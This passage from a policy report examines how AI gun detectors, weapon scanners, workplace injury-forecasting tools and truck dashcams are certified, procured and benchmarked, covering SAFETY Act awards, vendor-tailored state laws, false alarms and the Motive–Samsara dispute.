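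| Typical product | Not yet tested or used in real operations | Some operational use | Substantial use |
| Seller's liability after an attack | Capped | Capped | None, if a special defence succeeds |
| Attacks covered | Those during the award's term | Later ones too, if the buyer installed the product during the term | Later ones too, if the buyer installed the product during the term |

A DT&E award normally lasts no more than three years, and DHS can end it at any time over safety concerns. A full Designation normally lasts five years and is renewable.

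The cap equals the liability insurance that DHS requires the seller to carry. The law, reprinted in the United States Code's *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023), bars DHS from requiring so much insurance that its cost would unreasonably distort the product's price. If DHS set the insurance at $10 million and families have claims worth $60 million, the families can recover at most $10 million in total from the seller. Courts also can't award punitive damages, and only people who suffered physical harm can recover for pain and distress.

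Certification adds a presumption that the "government contractor defence" applies. If that defence succeeds, the seller isn't liable at all. Families can overcome the presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct in giving DHS information about the product, so proof that the detector missed an obvious gun wouldn't be enough.

Buyers benefit too. The Department of Homeland Security interprets the law to mean that only the seller can be sued over the product's alleged failure, according to its *FAQs*. A school that installed an approved detector would therefore have a defence if families blamed it for the detector's mistake. That defence presumably wouldn't cover a claim that the school left a door unlocked. It is uncertain how well these protections would hold up in court. Inside Government Contracts' *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense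 for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (2015) reported that no court had yet tested them, 13 years after Congress created them.

All of these liability protections depend on an "act of terrorism", and the Secretary of Homeland Security decides whether one has occurred. The statute requires an unlawful act that causes harm and involves a weapon or other method intended to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss. It doesn't mention a political motive, so a school shooting might qualify, but no school can count on it. If there is no act of terrorism, the law doesn't limit anyone's liability. If police responding to a false alert injure a student, ordinary negligence law applies to the school and the software company.

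### Experts review the evidence, but the seller supplies it

DHS doesn't appear to test the products itself. The seller applies, explains how its product qualifies and submits the evidence. Reviewers from federal agencies, national laboratories and universities then assess the evidence. For Certification, DHS also reviews the design to decide whether the product will perform as intended, but the seller carries out the safety and hazard analyses.

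This review is independent, unlike a self-declaration, but it isn't an independent performance test, because a seller can qualify for a full Designation by showing that the product worked "during operational testing or through prior use". The law directs DHS to evaluate all the scientific studies that can feasibly be conducted, but sets no minimum sensitivity or limit on false alarms.

Several of the other criteria don't concern performance. For example, DHS considers the size of the seller's potential liability and whether the product would probably stay off the market without protection. The second of these is an odd fit for gun detection, since ZeroEyes's main rival, Omnilert, was already in hundreds of schools before it had an award.

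The public list of approved products describes what each one does but gives no accuracy figures. The entry for Omnilert includes "model and software updates" in the approved technology. Sellers must report significant modifications to DHS but not routine ones, so a school can't tell from the list whether DHS has reviewed the version running on its cameras.

Companies still present the award as proof of quality. Omnilert (2025) announced that recognition "is only given to effective anti-terrorism products and services". The federal government is more careful in its own purchasing. A standard purchasing clause in CustomsMobile's *Safety Act Block Designation/Certification* (2009) states that neither Designation nor Certification is "in any way a requirement", and leaves bidders to decide whether to apply.

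### How the award became a condition of purchase

In 2023, Michigan and Utah passed laws that required gun detection software to have the federal designation, which is otherwise an optional liability protection. At least six other states considered similar wording in 2024.

| State | What happened to the requirement |
|---|---|
| Michigan, Utah | Enacted in 2023 |
| Iowa | Enacted in 2024, with a delay until July 2025 |
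| Kansas | Passed with other criteria in 2024; the governor vetoed them |
| Missouri | Passed in 2024; the governor vetoed the funding |
| Colorado, Wisconsin | Legislators removed it from their bills |
| Louisiana | Proposed in 2024 |

Lieb and Hanna (2024) reported in *Just 1 company appears to meet requirements in several states* that ZeroEyes seemed to be the only company that qualified under most of these measures. At that time ZeroEyes held only the DT&E award, which is for products that need more proof. It had received the award in March 2022, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Developmental Testing & Evaluation (DT&E) Designations*, and it didn't announce a full Designation until autumn 2024. Legislators thought they were requiring proven software, but a DT&E award could satisfy the rule they wrote.

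Kansas went further than the other states. Its 2024 budget bill offered school districts up to $5 million in matching grants, but only for software that met a long list of conditions:

- a patent and the federal anti-terrorism designation
- use in at least 30 states, with both public and private customers
- the ability to detect three broad classes of firearm, with at least 300 subclasses and 2,000 "permutations"
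- development in the United States without third-party or open-source data
- an operations centre with "highly trained analysts"

None of these conditions measures accuracy. A detector could have labels for 300 kinds of gun and still miss half the guns that students carry past the camera. The 30-state condition measures sales, and it would exclude a better product launched last year.

The list closely matched what ZeroEyes had told legislators about itself. The company hired four lobbyists in Kansas, and its chief strategy officer, Kieran Carroll, gave a House committee a live demonstration in February 2024 (Carpenter, 2024, *Kansas bill dangles cash to persuade K-12 school districts*). Because the hearing was "informational", competitors could not present their own products. An early version of the bill named ZeroEyes. The final version dropped the name but kept the criteria, and it passed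 115 to 2 in the House and 35 to 2 in the Senate.

Omnilert had no patent, no federal award and customers in fewer than 30 states, though it was monitoring 7,500 cameras for schools in Baltimore County, Maryland. It said that four of the bill's eight conditions excluded every company except ZeroEyes. Some of the same wording appeared in Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 442* (2024), which asked for software developed "without the use of any third-party or open-source data", a condition with no obvious connection to detecting guns.

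### Two vetoes and a grace period

Kansas's Democratic governor, Laura Kelly, struck out the criteria in May 2024 but kept the $5 million for school safety. According to Insurance Journal, she said the wording would have made the programme "a no-bid contract" and that schools should be free to spend the money on other things, such as communications systems or security staff. The following month Missouri's Republican governor, Mike Parson, vetoed $2.5 million in grants. He objected that the measure "appears to describe a specific vendor's platform" (ABC News, *Missouri governor vetoes school safety initiative to fund gun-detection surveillance systems*), but he also wanted to cut spending.

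Iowa kept the requirement but gave suppliers until 1 July 2025 to get the award. This helped at least one supplier, Omnilert, whose software was approved on 21 March 2025 with an award that runs until March 2030, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Approved Technologies*. Ross Wilburn, a Democratic legislator in Iowa, had a more basic objection that a grace period doesn't answer. He argued that Congress meant the designation to encourage companies to develop technology, not to give one company an advantage over another.

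ZeroEyes says it doesn't pay legislators to write it into bills. Its co-founder Sam Alaimo told Lieb and Hanna that legislators who require the award are "making sure they're getting a vetted technology". Carroll defended the Kansas criteria as standards that had worked well in other states. The company also told the Kansas committee that its alerts led directly to about a dozen arrests in 2023. The arrests are evidence that the system can find real guns, but they don't show how many guns it missed, a limitation they share with the rescues claimed for a drowning detector.

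In October 2024, five months after the Kansas veto, ZeroEyes left an industry group, saying that national standards shouldn't serve "merely" the interests of a single vendor (ZeroEyes' *Concern over ZeroNow Leadership Leads to Departure* (2024)). In the same announcement, ZeroEyes described itself as the only maker of gun detection software with the full federal Designation.

### Kansas tries again

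In February 2025, a new bill, Kansas Legislature's *House Bill No. 2381* (2025), proposed spending $20 million on gun detection from a single private vendor, whose software had to be "fully designated" under the SAFETY Act. Omnilert did not receive its own Designation until five weeks later, so the wording again favoured ZeroEyes. The bill never left committee.

The money came through the state budget instead. The House added $7 million, the Senate removed it, and negotiators from both chambers settled on $10 million, according to Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Office of the Attorney General* (2025). They limited the money to public school buildings and to two years. Kelly signed the budget, and this time the state invited bids.

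Three companies bid for Kansas's $10 million contract in October 2025: ZeroEyes, Gades Sales of Wichita and CIS Data Services of Missouri. *Kobach opens up funding for AI gun detection software* (Kaminski, 2026) reports that ZeroEyes won and that the attorney general was accepting applications from schools. *Kansas looking at three bidders for $10 million contract* (Carpenter, 2025) noted that state law called for working installations by the end of February, but applications opened only in mid-January.

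The Kansas Attorney General's *Kansas Safe and Secure Firearm Detection Grant Program* allots $2.5 million to each of the state's four congressional districts, limits each school district to $500,000, and pays schools in the order they apply. A school with a grant must arrange its invoice with the "State-selected vendor", so it can't use the money for another vendor's software.

Competitive bidding is a clear improvement on the 2024 bill because it at least let other companies make an offer. But before the bidding, the advocacy group Kansas Action for Children (2025) wrote that the money was for ZeroEyes, even though it had to go through the formal process. The state hasn't published the bids' financial details, and without the scores and any test results, outsiders can't judge whether the best detector won.

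The grants won't cover the whole state. In 2024, Carroll estimated that monitoring 25 cameras in each of Kansas's 1,300 school buildings would cost $8.5 million a year, or about $6,500 per building. At that price, $10 million would pay for about 60% of the buildings for two years. The state has also stopped funding its general school security grants, for which 188 districts had requested $14 million in 2023. The gun detection programme doesn't pay for better locks, for example, and Senator Pat Pettey objected that schools wanting security money now have no other option.

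### What happens in schools

Public evidence about performance consists mainly of incidents. The award each product held at the time was as follows.

| Incident | Product | Award at the time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022, New York State: a seven-inch knife gets through a school's scanner, and a student is stabbed with it | Evolv Express | Designation |
| January 2025, Nashville: software doesn't detect a student's gun before a fatal shooting in a high school cafeteria | Omnilert | No full Designation until two months later |
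| October 2025, Baltimore County: software mistakes a crisp packet for a gun, and police handcuff a 16-year-old | Omnilert | Designation |
| December 2025, Florida: software mistakes a clarinet for a gun, and a middle school locks down | ZeroEyes | Designation |

In Nashville, the district said the gun hadn't been visible to the cameras in a way the software could detect. All camera software has this limit, because it can't find a gun in a bag or under a coat. ZeroEyes acknowledges that it can't detect concealed weapons, according to The Sentinel's *AI gun detection software coming to Kansas schools* (2025). A school may therefore get its first alert only when the attacker draws the gun.

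Human review didn't prevent either false alarm. In Baltimore County, the district's security staff had cancelled the alert, but the principal missed the cancellation and the school's police officer called for help. In Florida, a ZeroEyes reviewer looked at the image and passed it on. ZeroEyes defended the decision, saying the student had been holding the clarinet like a rifle. Passing on such images is a reasonable policy if real guns are at stake, but schools should know about it before they decide how armed officers will respond.

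Four incidents can't establish an error rate. Independent figures for the sensitivity of ZeroEyes's or Omnilert's software are hard to find, and schools don't routinely publish their false alarms. A useful study would have actors carry replica guns past ordinary school cameras, in different light and in crowds, and count both misses and false alerts.

More is known about Evolv Express, a walk-through scanner that looks for concealed weapons. In a 2021 test by a sports-security centre at the University of Southern Mississippi, it missed large knives in 42% of 24 passes. With so few passes, the true figure could be anywhere from about 22% to 63%. DHS approved the scanner the following March but doesn't publish the evidence it reviews, so buyers can't tell whether it saw that result. In a 2024 trial in New York's subway, police reported 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns in 2,749 scans,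 so about 9% of the alarms were correct. At the same false-alarm rate, a school of 1,000 students would search about 43 of them needlessly every morning.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, took action against Evolv in November 2024, accusing it of deceiving customers with claims that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. The commission cited the 2022 stabbing. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing, agreeing to let certain schools cancel their contracts and to stop making unsupported claims about performance. It said the case concerned its past marketing, not whether its system was effective.

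Evolv kept its federal award, which runs until March 2027 according to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The department's *Approved Technologies* also lists a May 2026 approval for the company's bag scanner. The two agencies' positions were compatible, because DHS had decided that the scanner qualified for liability protection, while the other agency objected to what Evolv told schools about it. But a state that treated the award as a quality mark would have approved Evolv throughout.

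### Three questions in one rule

A state that requires the SAFETY Act award is using it to settle three separate matters.

| Question | What the award establishes | What a school still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool work? | Reviewers accepted the seller's evidence | Sensitivity and false alarms on school cameras |
| Who pays if it fails? | The seller, up to a cap, after an act of terrorism | Contract terms for ordinary shootings and false alarms |
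| Who may sell it? | Nothing | A fair competition |

The argument for such a requirement is that small buyers have limited means to test products themselves. A rural district with four schools and no security engineer can't run the long trials needed to check a sensitivity claim, and may have to rely on a persuasive demonstration. DHS can call on specialists in sensors and software, and their review costs the district nothing. The award also shows that the seller had to arrange liability insurance, which a start-up without the award may lack. Kristey Williams, who chaired the Kansas committee, added that ordinary bidding would take too long when children's safety was at stake.

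These are good reasons for a state to check products on behalf of its schools, but they don't do much to justify relying on this particular check, since the district still doesn't know how often the detector works. The liability protection is also narrower than a sales presentation makes it sound. Urgent Communications' *ZeroEyes earns key DHS designation, reducing legal liability for customers* correctly states that it applies only to claims from acts of terrorism, so it doesn't cover false alarms, which schools are much more likely to experience. A cap on damages also reduces both the compensation for injured students and the amount the seller stands to lose if its detector misses a gun.

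Requiring a full Designation also protects the companies that earn one first. Omnilert describes the award as a "multi-year process", and sellers generally need operational use to qualify. If enough states require one, new companies will struggle to get that experience. The DT&E award is meant to solve this problem by covering trial deployments, but it doesn't help when a state demands a "fully designated" product. The need for speed doesn't justify the exclusion, since Kansas could have set a short deadline for bids.

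Jason Stoddard, who directs school safety for a Maryland district and chairs a national council of school safety directors, called the 30-state condition probably the "most egregious" thing he had ever read in legislation. He likes the technology but doubts that it should be the priority for 95% of American schools. A purchasing rule limited to one kind of product makes that problem worse, because the state decides what schools need before it compares suppliers.

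A state could keep the benefit of central checking without these drawbacks. It could accept the federal award as evidence that a seller is insured and let competitors prove it in other ways, as European public buyers must do with labels. It could also pay an independent laboratory to run every bidder's software on the same school footage, including staged incidents with replica guns, and publish the misses and false alarms. Kansas has one vendor and a two-year programme, so it could still do this before deciding whether to spend more.

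## Workplace and fleet safety tools: buying without an established certificate

Kansas schools could spend their state grants only on the gun detector the state had selected. Employers and trucking companies can choose almost any safety tool on the market, but no established certificate shows how well a tool predicts harm.

Injury-forecasting software combines site inspection reports with accident records and other data to predict where someone is most likely to get hurt. Cameras on building sites and in factories check whether workers are wearing hard hats and other protective equipment. Cameras in truck cabs monitor the driver and the road and sound an alert when, for example, the driver uses a phone or follows another vehicle too closely.

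In a 2024 survey of employers in safety-sensitive industries, 20% said they were using predictive analytics, 16% were testing it and 29% were considering it, according to *Predictive Analytics* by the National Safety Council (NSC), an American non-profit. Construction had the highest share using or testing it, at 44%. The NSC's definition includes forecasts of bad weather, so the share of employers forecasting injuries is probably lower. Many also lack the data to forecast injuries well. *Statement of Lorraine Martin* (Martin, 2026), the NSC chief executive's testimony to Congress, cites a report in which only 11% of respondents had fully digital systems for managing health and safety.

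There appears to be no product certificate in general use that tests how well these tools predict. The NSC advises employers to use accurate data and keep people involved, but it doesn't name a certificate. It helped revise ASTM E2920-26, a standard on preventing serious injuries, but that standard covers an organisation's practices, as management-system certificates do. The European Union's AI Act lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour as high-risk. From December 2027 this could cover many driver-facing cameras, though their makers will be able to assess compliance themselves.

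Employers can fairly easily make up for the lack of a certificate when buying a camera that detects missing helmets, because they can stage the event themselves. A site manager who wants to check for 90% sensitivity could ask volunteers to walk past bareheaded 29 times in a safe area, in different light and at different distances, and see whether the camera catches them every time. Ordinary footage of workers wearing helmets would reveal false alerts.

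Injury forecasts are much harder to test because nobody can stage injuries. Suppose a company has 40 sites, and its software marks ten of them as high-risk for the next three months. Six of the eight injuries in that period happen at those ten sites. If the ten sites account for 60% of all hours worked, the company would expect about five of the eight injuries there anyway, so six is weak evidence that the software works. The company should compare the software with a simple ranking of sites by hours worked and past injuries, using records the vendor has never seen.

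### Screening and pilots

Many large companies screen contractors before letting them bid, typically on injury rates, insurance and written safety policies. Freight brokers, who match cargo with trucking companies, now have more reason to do the same. A 2026 Supreme Court ruling removed a federal protection against injury lawsuits against them in state courts, according to Overdrive's *Parking, predatory truck leasing, ELD certification* (2026). Heavy Duty Trucking's *A Camera Isn't a Safety Program* (2026), an article sponsored by the camera maker Lytx, tells carriers that footage alone may not satisfy brokers, who also look for policies, training and incident reporting.

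This kind of screening reveals little about how well a carrier's camera works. Injury rates can also mislead. According to Martin, recorded US workplace injuries fell from 3.2 to 2.3 per 100 workers between 2014 and 2024, while the death rate stayed at 2.9 per 100,000. A contractor may therefore improve its injury rate without making fatal accidents less likely.

A pilot in the buyer's own workplace or vehicles is usually better evidence. To compare two truck cameras, a fleet operator could fit both in the same cabs for a month and have someone watch a random sample of the recordings without seeing the alerts. The operator could then count each camera's misses and false alerts. Without that review, the operator would know only which camera raised more alerts, which doesn't necessarily make it the better one.

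### Two months without an injury

Vendors also rely on customers' reports of fewer accidents. The trade magazine Fleet Maintenance reported on a company survey of 1,110 fleets, in which 53% said they had fewer accidents after using preventive measures such as driver coaching. The survey recorded the fleets' own impressions and had no comparison group.

According to Martin's testimony, Service Center Metals, an American company, tried a camera system at its loading docks in 2023. Workers there climb on and off trucks up to 14 times an hour, and airbags cushion them if they fall. The system checked for missing, damaged or under-inflated airbags. In the next two months, the company reported no near misses and no injuries requiring first aid.

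Martin gives no injury figures from before the pilot, and two months is a very short time. Suppose 50 people work at the docks and have the national average of 2.3 recorded injuries per 100 workers a year. They would average 0.19 injuries in two months, so they would have an 83% chance of having none even if the cameras had no effect. That average excludes minor injuries that need only first aid, which are more common. Two months without any of those is less likely to be luck, but the earlier figures are needed to work out how much less.

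The company would also have to report the hours worked, because a less busy dock has fewer injuries. Six injuries in 300,000 hours and four in 200,000 are the same rate. The formula for a camera's false alarms also applies to injuries. The 50 workers would have to go about 2.6 years without a recorded injury to show with 95% confidence that their rate was below the national average.

A comparison group of similar docks without cameras would help rule out other explanations, such as better weather or a new supervisor. A company installing cameras in stages can create such a group cheaply by choosing at random which docks get them first.

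Random choice also protects against regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose 100 docks are equally dangerous and average two injuries a year each. In any one year, about five of them will have five or more injuries by chance, averaging 5.4 each. If the company puts cameras on those five docks, their injuries will probably fall to about two each the next year, a drop of 63%, even if the cameras have no effect. Martin doesn't say how Service Center Metals chose its docks.

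The airbag figures are more convincing. Daily compliance rose from 25% to more than 90%, probably too large a change to be luck. A buyer should still ask whether a person checked the airbags or the company relied on the cameras' count, which would omit any damage the cameras missed. Workers also reported five times as many unsafe conditions, which Martin attributes to a renewed focus on safety. That focus could fade after the pilot, so the company should measure compliance again a year later.

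The NSC also works with vendors, so it isn't a neutral judge of such claims. One vendor, CompScience, has built the NSC's model for preventing serious injuries into its hazard-detection software.

### The fight over truck-camera benchmarks

Motive and Samsara sell competing truck cameras. In a 2022 press release, *Strategy Analytics*, Motive announced that its camera had detected unsafe driving 89% of the time, compared with 61% for Lytx's and 15% for Samsara's. Motive had commissioned the test from a research firm. Motive then paid the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute for another test, and advertised a result of 86% for its own camera and 21% for Samsara's.

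*AI Dash Cam Performance Benchmark Testing* (Camden, Soccolich and colleagues, 2023) describes the Virginia Tech test. One driver on a test track made phone calls, texted with the phone in two positions, followed another vehicle too closely, rolled through stops and drove without a seatbelt. The driver did this by day, at twilight and at night, with the cameras in three positions on the windscreen.

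| Behaviour | Motive's likelihood of an alert compared with Lytx (95% interval) | Compared with Samsara (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 3.4 times (2.0–5.6) | 2.5 times (1.7–3.7) |
| Texting with the phone in the lap | 7.0 times (2.3–21.6) | 3.5 times (1.6–7.8) |
| Following too closely | 2.9 times (1.6–5.3) | 3.7 times (1.8–7.5) |

An alert counted as a success if it matched what the driver was doing. Camden and colleagues did not assess false alerts in depth, so an oversensitive camera could have scored well. Lytx had switched off its rolling-stop alert for all customers because of false alerts, so it got no score for that behaviour. Camden and colleagues also did not assess whether the cameras improve safety or whether one is better than another.

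After the study, Virginia Tech learned that the Samsara camera's seatbelt alert had not been properly enabled. That mistake alone probably doesn't explain the gap. If the six behaviours counted equally and Samsara scored nothing for seatbelts, leaving out that test would raise its average only from 21% to about 25%. The report's conclusions also list only results that favour Motive. They omit that, in the accompanying survey of 188 drivers, both rivals got better ratings than Motive for the sound of their seatbelt alerts.

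In February 2026, a private arbitrator awarded Samsara $30.3 million in a case against Motive, according to FreightWaves' *Samsara awarded $30M over Motive's marketing claims; Motive beats patent infringement case* (2026). The case also included allegations about access to Samsara's platform, so the amount can't be attributed to the advertising alone. Motive's product page, *AI Dashcam*, now carries a notice that the arbitrator found Motive's claims of being three to four times better than Samsara "literally false". The decision is sealed, so buyers can't find out exactly what was wrong with the comparison. The ruling also doesn't establish that Samsara's camera is as good as Motive's.

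Motive's chief executive, Shoaib Makani, told employees that customers choose the company because they test its cameras in their own vehicles for months, according to Fleet Maintenance's *Latest in Motive vs. Samsara legal saga* (2026). But a contract may forbid such tests. FreightWaves' *Motive defeats Samsara in IP infringement case*, an op-ed giving Motive's side, says that Samsara's terms of service prevent customers from benchmarking its products and that Motive's do not. A vendor can reasonably worry about tests run with the wrong settings, as the seatbelt mistake shows, but it could ask to check the settings instead of banning the tests. Before signing, a fleet should get written permission to compare products and share the results.

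In a later commissioned test, Virginia Tech's *AI Dash Cam Performance Testing* (2025) examined a Nauto camera using behaviours that the sponsor had selected. Work Truck's *Nauto Demonstrates Strong Performance in Distracted Driving Detection and Alert Timing* (2025) reported that the camera detected every case of smartphone use, and described the study as a direct comparison with the 2023 benchmark. But Virginia Tech tested Nauto's camera more than a year and a half after the others, and their makers may have improved them since. Fleets and insurers could get a fairer comparison by paying for a joint test of current versions, with settings each vendor has approved and a full count of false alerts.

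### Credit for going "Beyond Compliance"

In December 2015, Congress told the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates American trucking companies, to reward companies that do more than the law requires. The provision, *Beyond Compliance*, gave FMCSA 18 months to start doing so. Companies could earn credit for advanced safety equipment, better checks on drivers' fitness, or fleet safety tools and programmes. The credit could improve a company's position in the Safety Measurement System, which FMCSA uses to identify high-risk companies for investigation.

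Congress designed this credit better than most. It required FMCSA to set performance standards, let companies petition for a review of their technology, publish what qualified, and report to Congress within three years on how safely the credited carriers operated.

By April 2016, FMCSA had held three listening sessions and was asking for public comments, according to *FMCSA Seeks Input on Beyond Compliance Recognition Program* (Cullen, 2016). The agency also said that carriers in the programme would get no relief from existing rules. Eleven years after the law passed, FMCSA has not gone beyond consultation, and there is still no programme.

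The Truckload Carriers Association's *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration*, a 2026 reform proposal, blames a general shortage of resources for FMCSA's unfinished work. The agency has 1,118 employees to oversee nearly 8 million carriers, drivers and vehicles. The task was also hard because FMCSA would have needed standards for products as different as cameras, brakes and management software. The same 2015 law ordered changes to the measurement system, and FMCSA still hasn't finished them, which probably made it harder to decide what a credit should be worth.

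FMCSA could have moved faster by letting makers certify their own products, as it does for the electronic devices that log drivers' hours. The association warns that carriers may rely on a listed logging device for months before anyone identifies its defects. A mistake with safety credits could be worse, because FMCSA might fail to investigate a carrier that had earned credit for a weak camera, or for a good one whose alerts it ignored.

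Congress returned to the idea in May 2026, when a House committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year transport bill. The bill would require a final rule on Beyond Compliance and a briefing every six months until the rule is issued, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *ANS BUILD America 250 Section by Section*. The rule would have to consider driver training and experience, so carriers might earn credit without buying any technology.

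The full House never voted on the bill and probably won't before the new Congress meets in January, according to *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026). Congress has extended existing transport programmes until 11 December, according to *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11* (Obando, 2026). The provision could return, because Rick Larsen, the Democrat due to lead the committee, wants to start next year's negotiations from this bill. The Truckload Carriers Association would go further and count safety technology in carriers' official fitness ratings. Its members would benefit, but it sensibly proposes counting only investments that are verifiable and "aligned with reductions in crash risk".

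### When the employer ignores the warnings

A tool that works well can still create a legal problem for its buyer. Suppose a warehouse camera records 400 near-collisions between forklifts and pedestrians in a month, and managers respond to 60 of them. A forklift then hits someone at a corner where many of the other 340 occurred. Without the camera, the company might have argued that it didn't know the corner was dangerous, but the dated alerts and video show that it had been warned.

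American employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. Alerts from a predictive safety tool could help the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) prove that an employer knew of a hazard. If OSHA shows that a violation was wilful, the maximum fine is ten times that for an ordinary serious violation. OSHA has fewer than 700 compliance officers, according to testimony reported by SHRM, an association for human resources staff, so many employers will first face this evidence in a lawsuit. Workers' compensation laws usually stop employees from suing their own employer for negligence, but a motorist hit by a truck can sue, and their lawyers can usually demand the camera records. A fleet that received 50 alerts about one driver's phone use and never spoke to the driver would find such a lawsuit hard to defend.

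False alerts add to the risk. If 200 of the 340 unanswered alerts were wrong, the company would have to show this after the accident, which is difficult unless someone recorded a reason for dismissing each one at the time.

The law can hold employers responsible for hazards they should have found with reasonable care, so choosing not to know may not protect them. Records of prompt repairs can also help in court. It is better to decide before switching the tool on who will answer each alert, how quickly, and what they will write down. If staff can handle only 100 alerts a month, the company should start with the most dangerous corners instead of letting 300 go unanswered. A certificate of accuracy wouldn't remove the legal risk of ignoring alerts, and might increase it, because an employer that had bought a certified tool would find it harder to argue it had good reason to distrust them.
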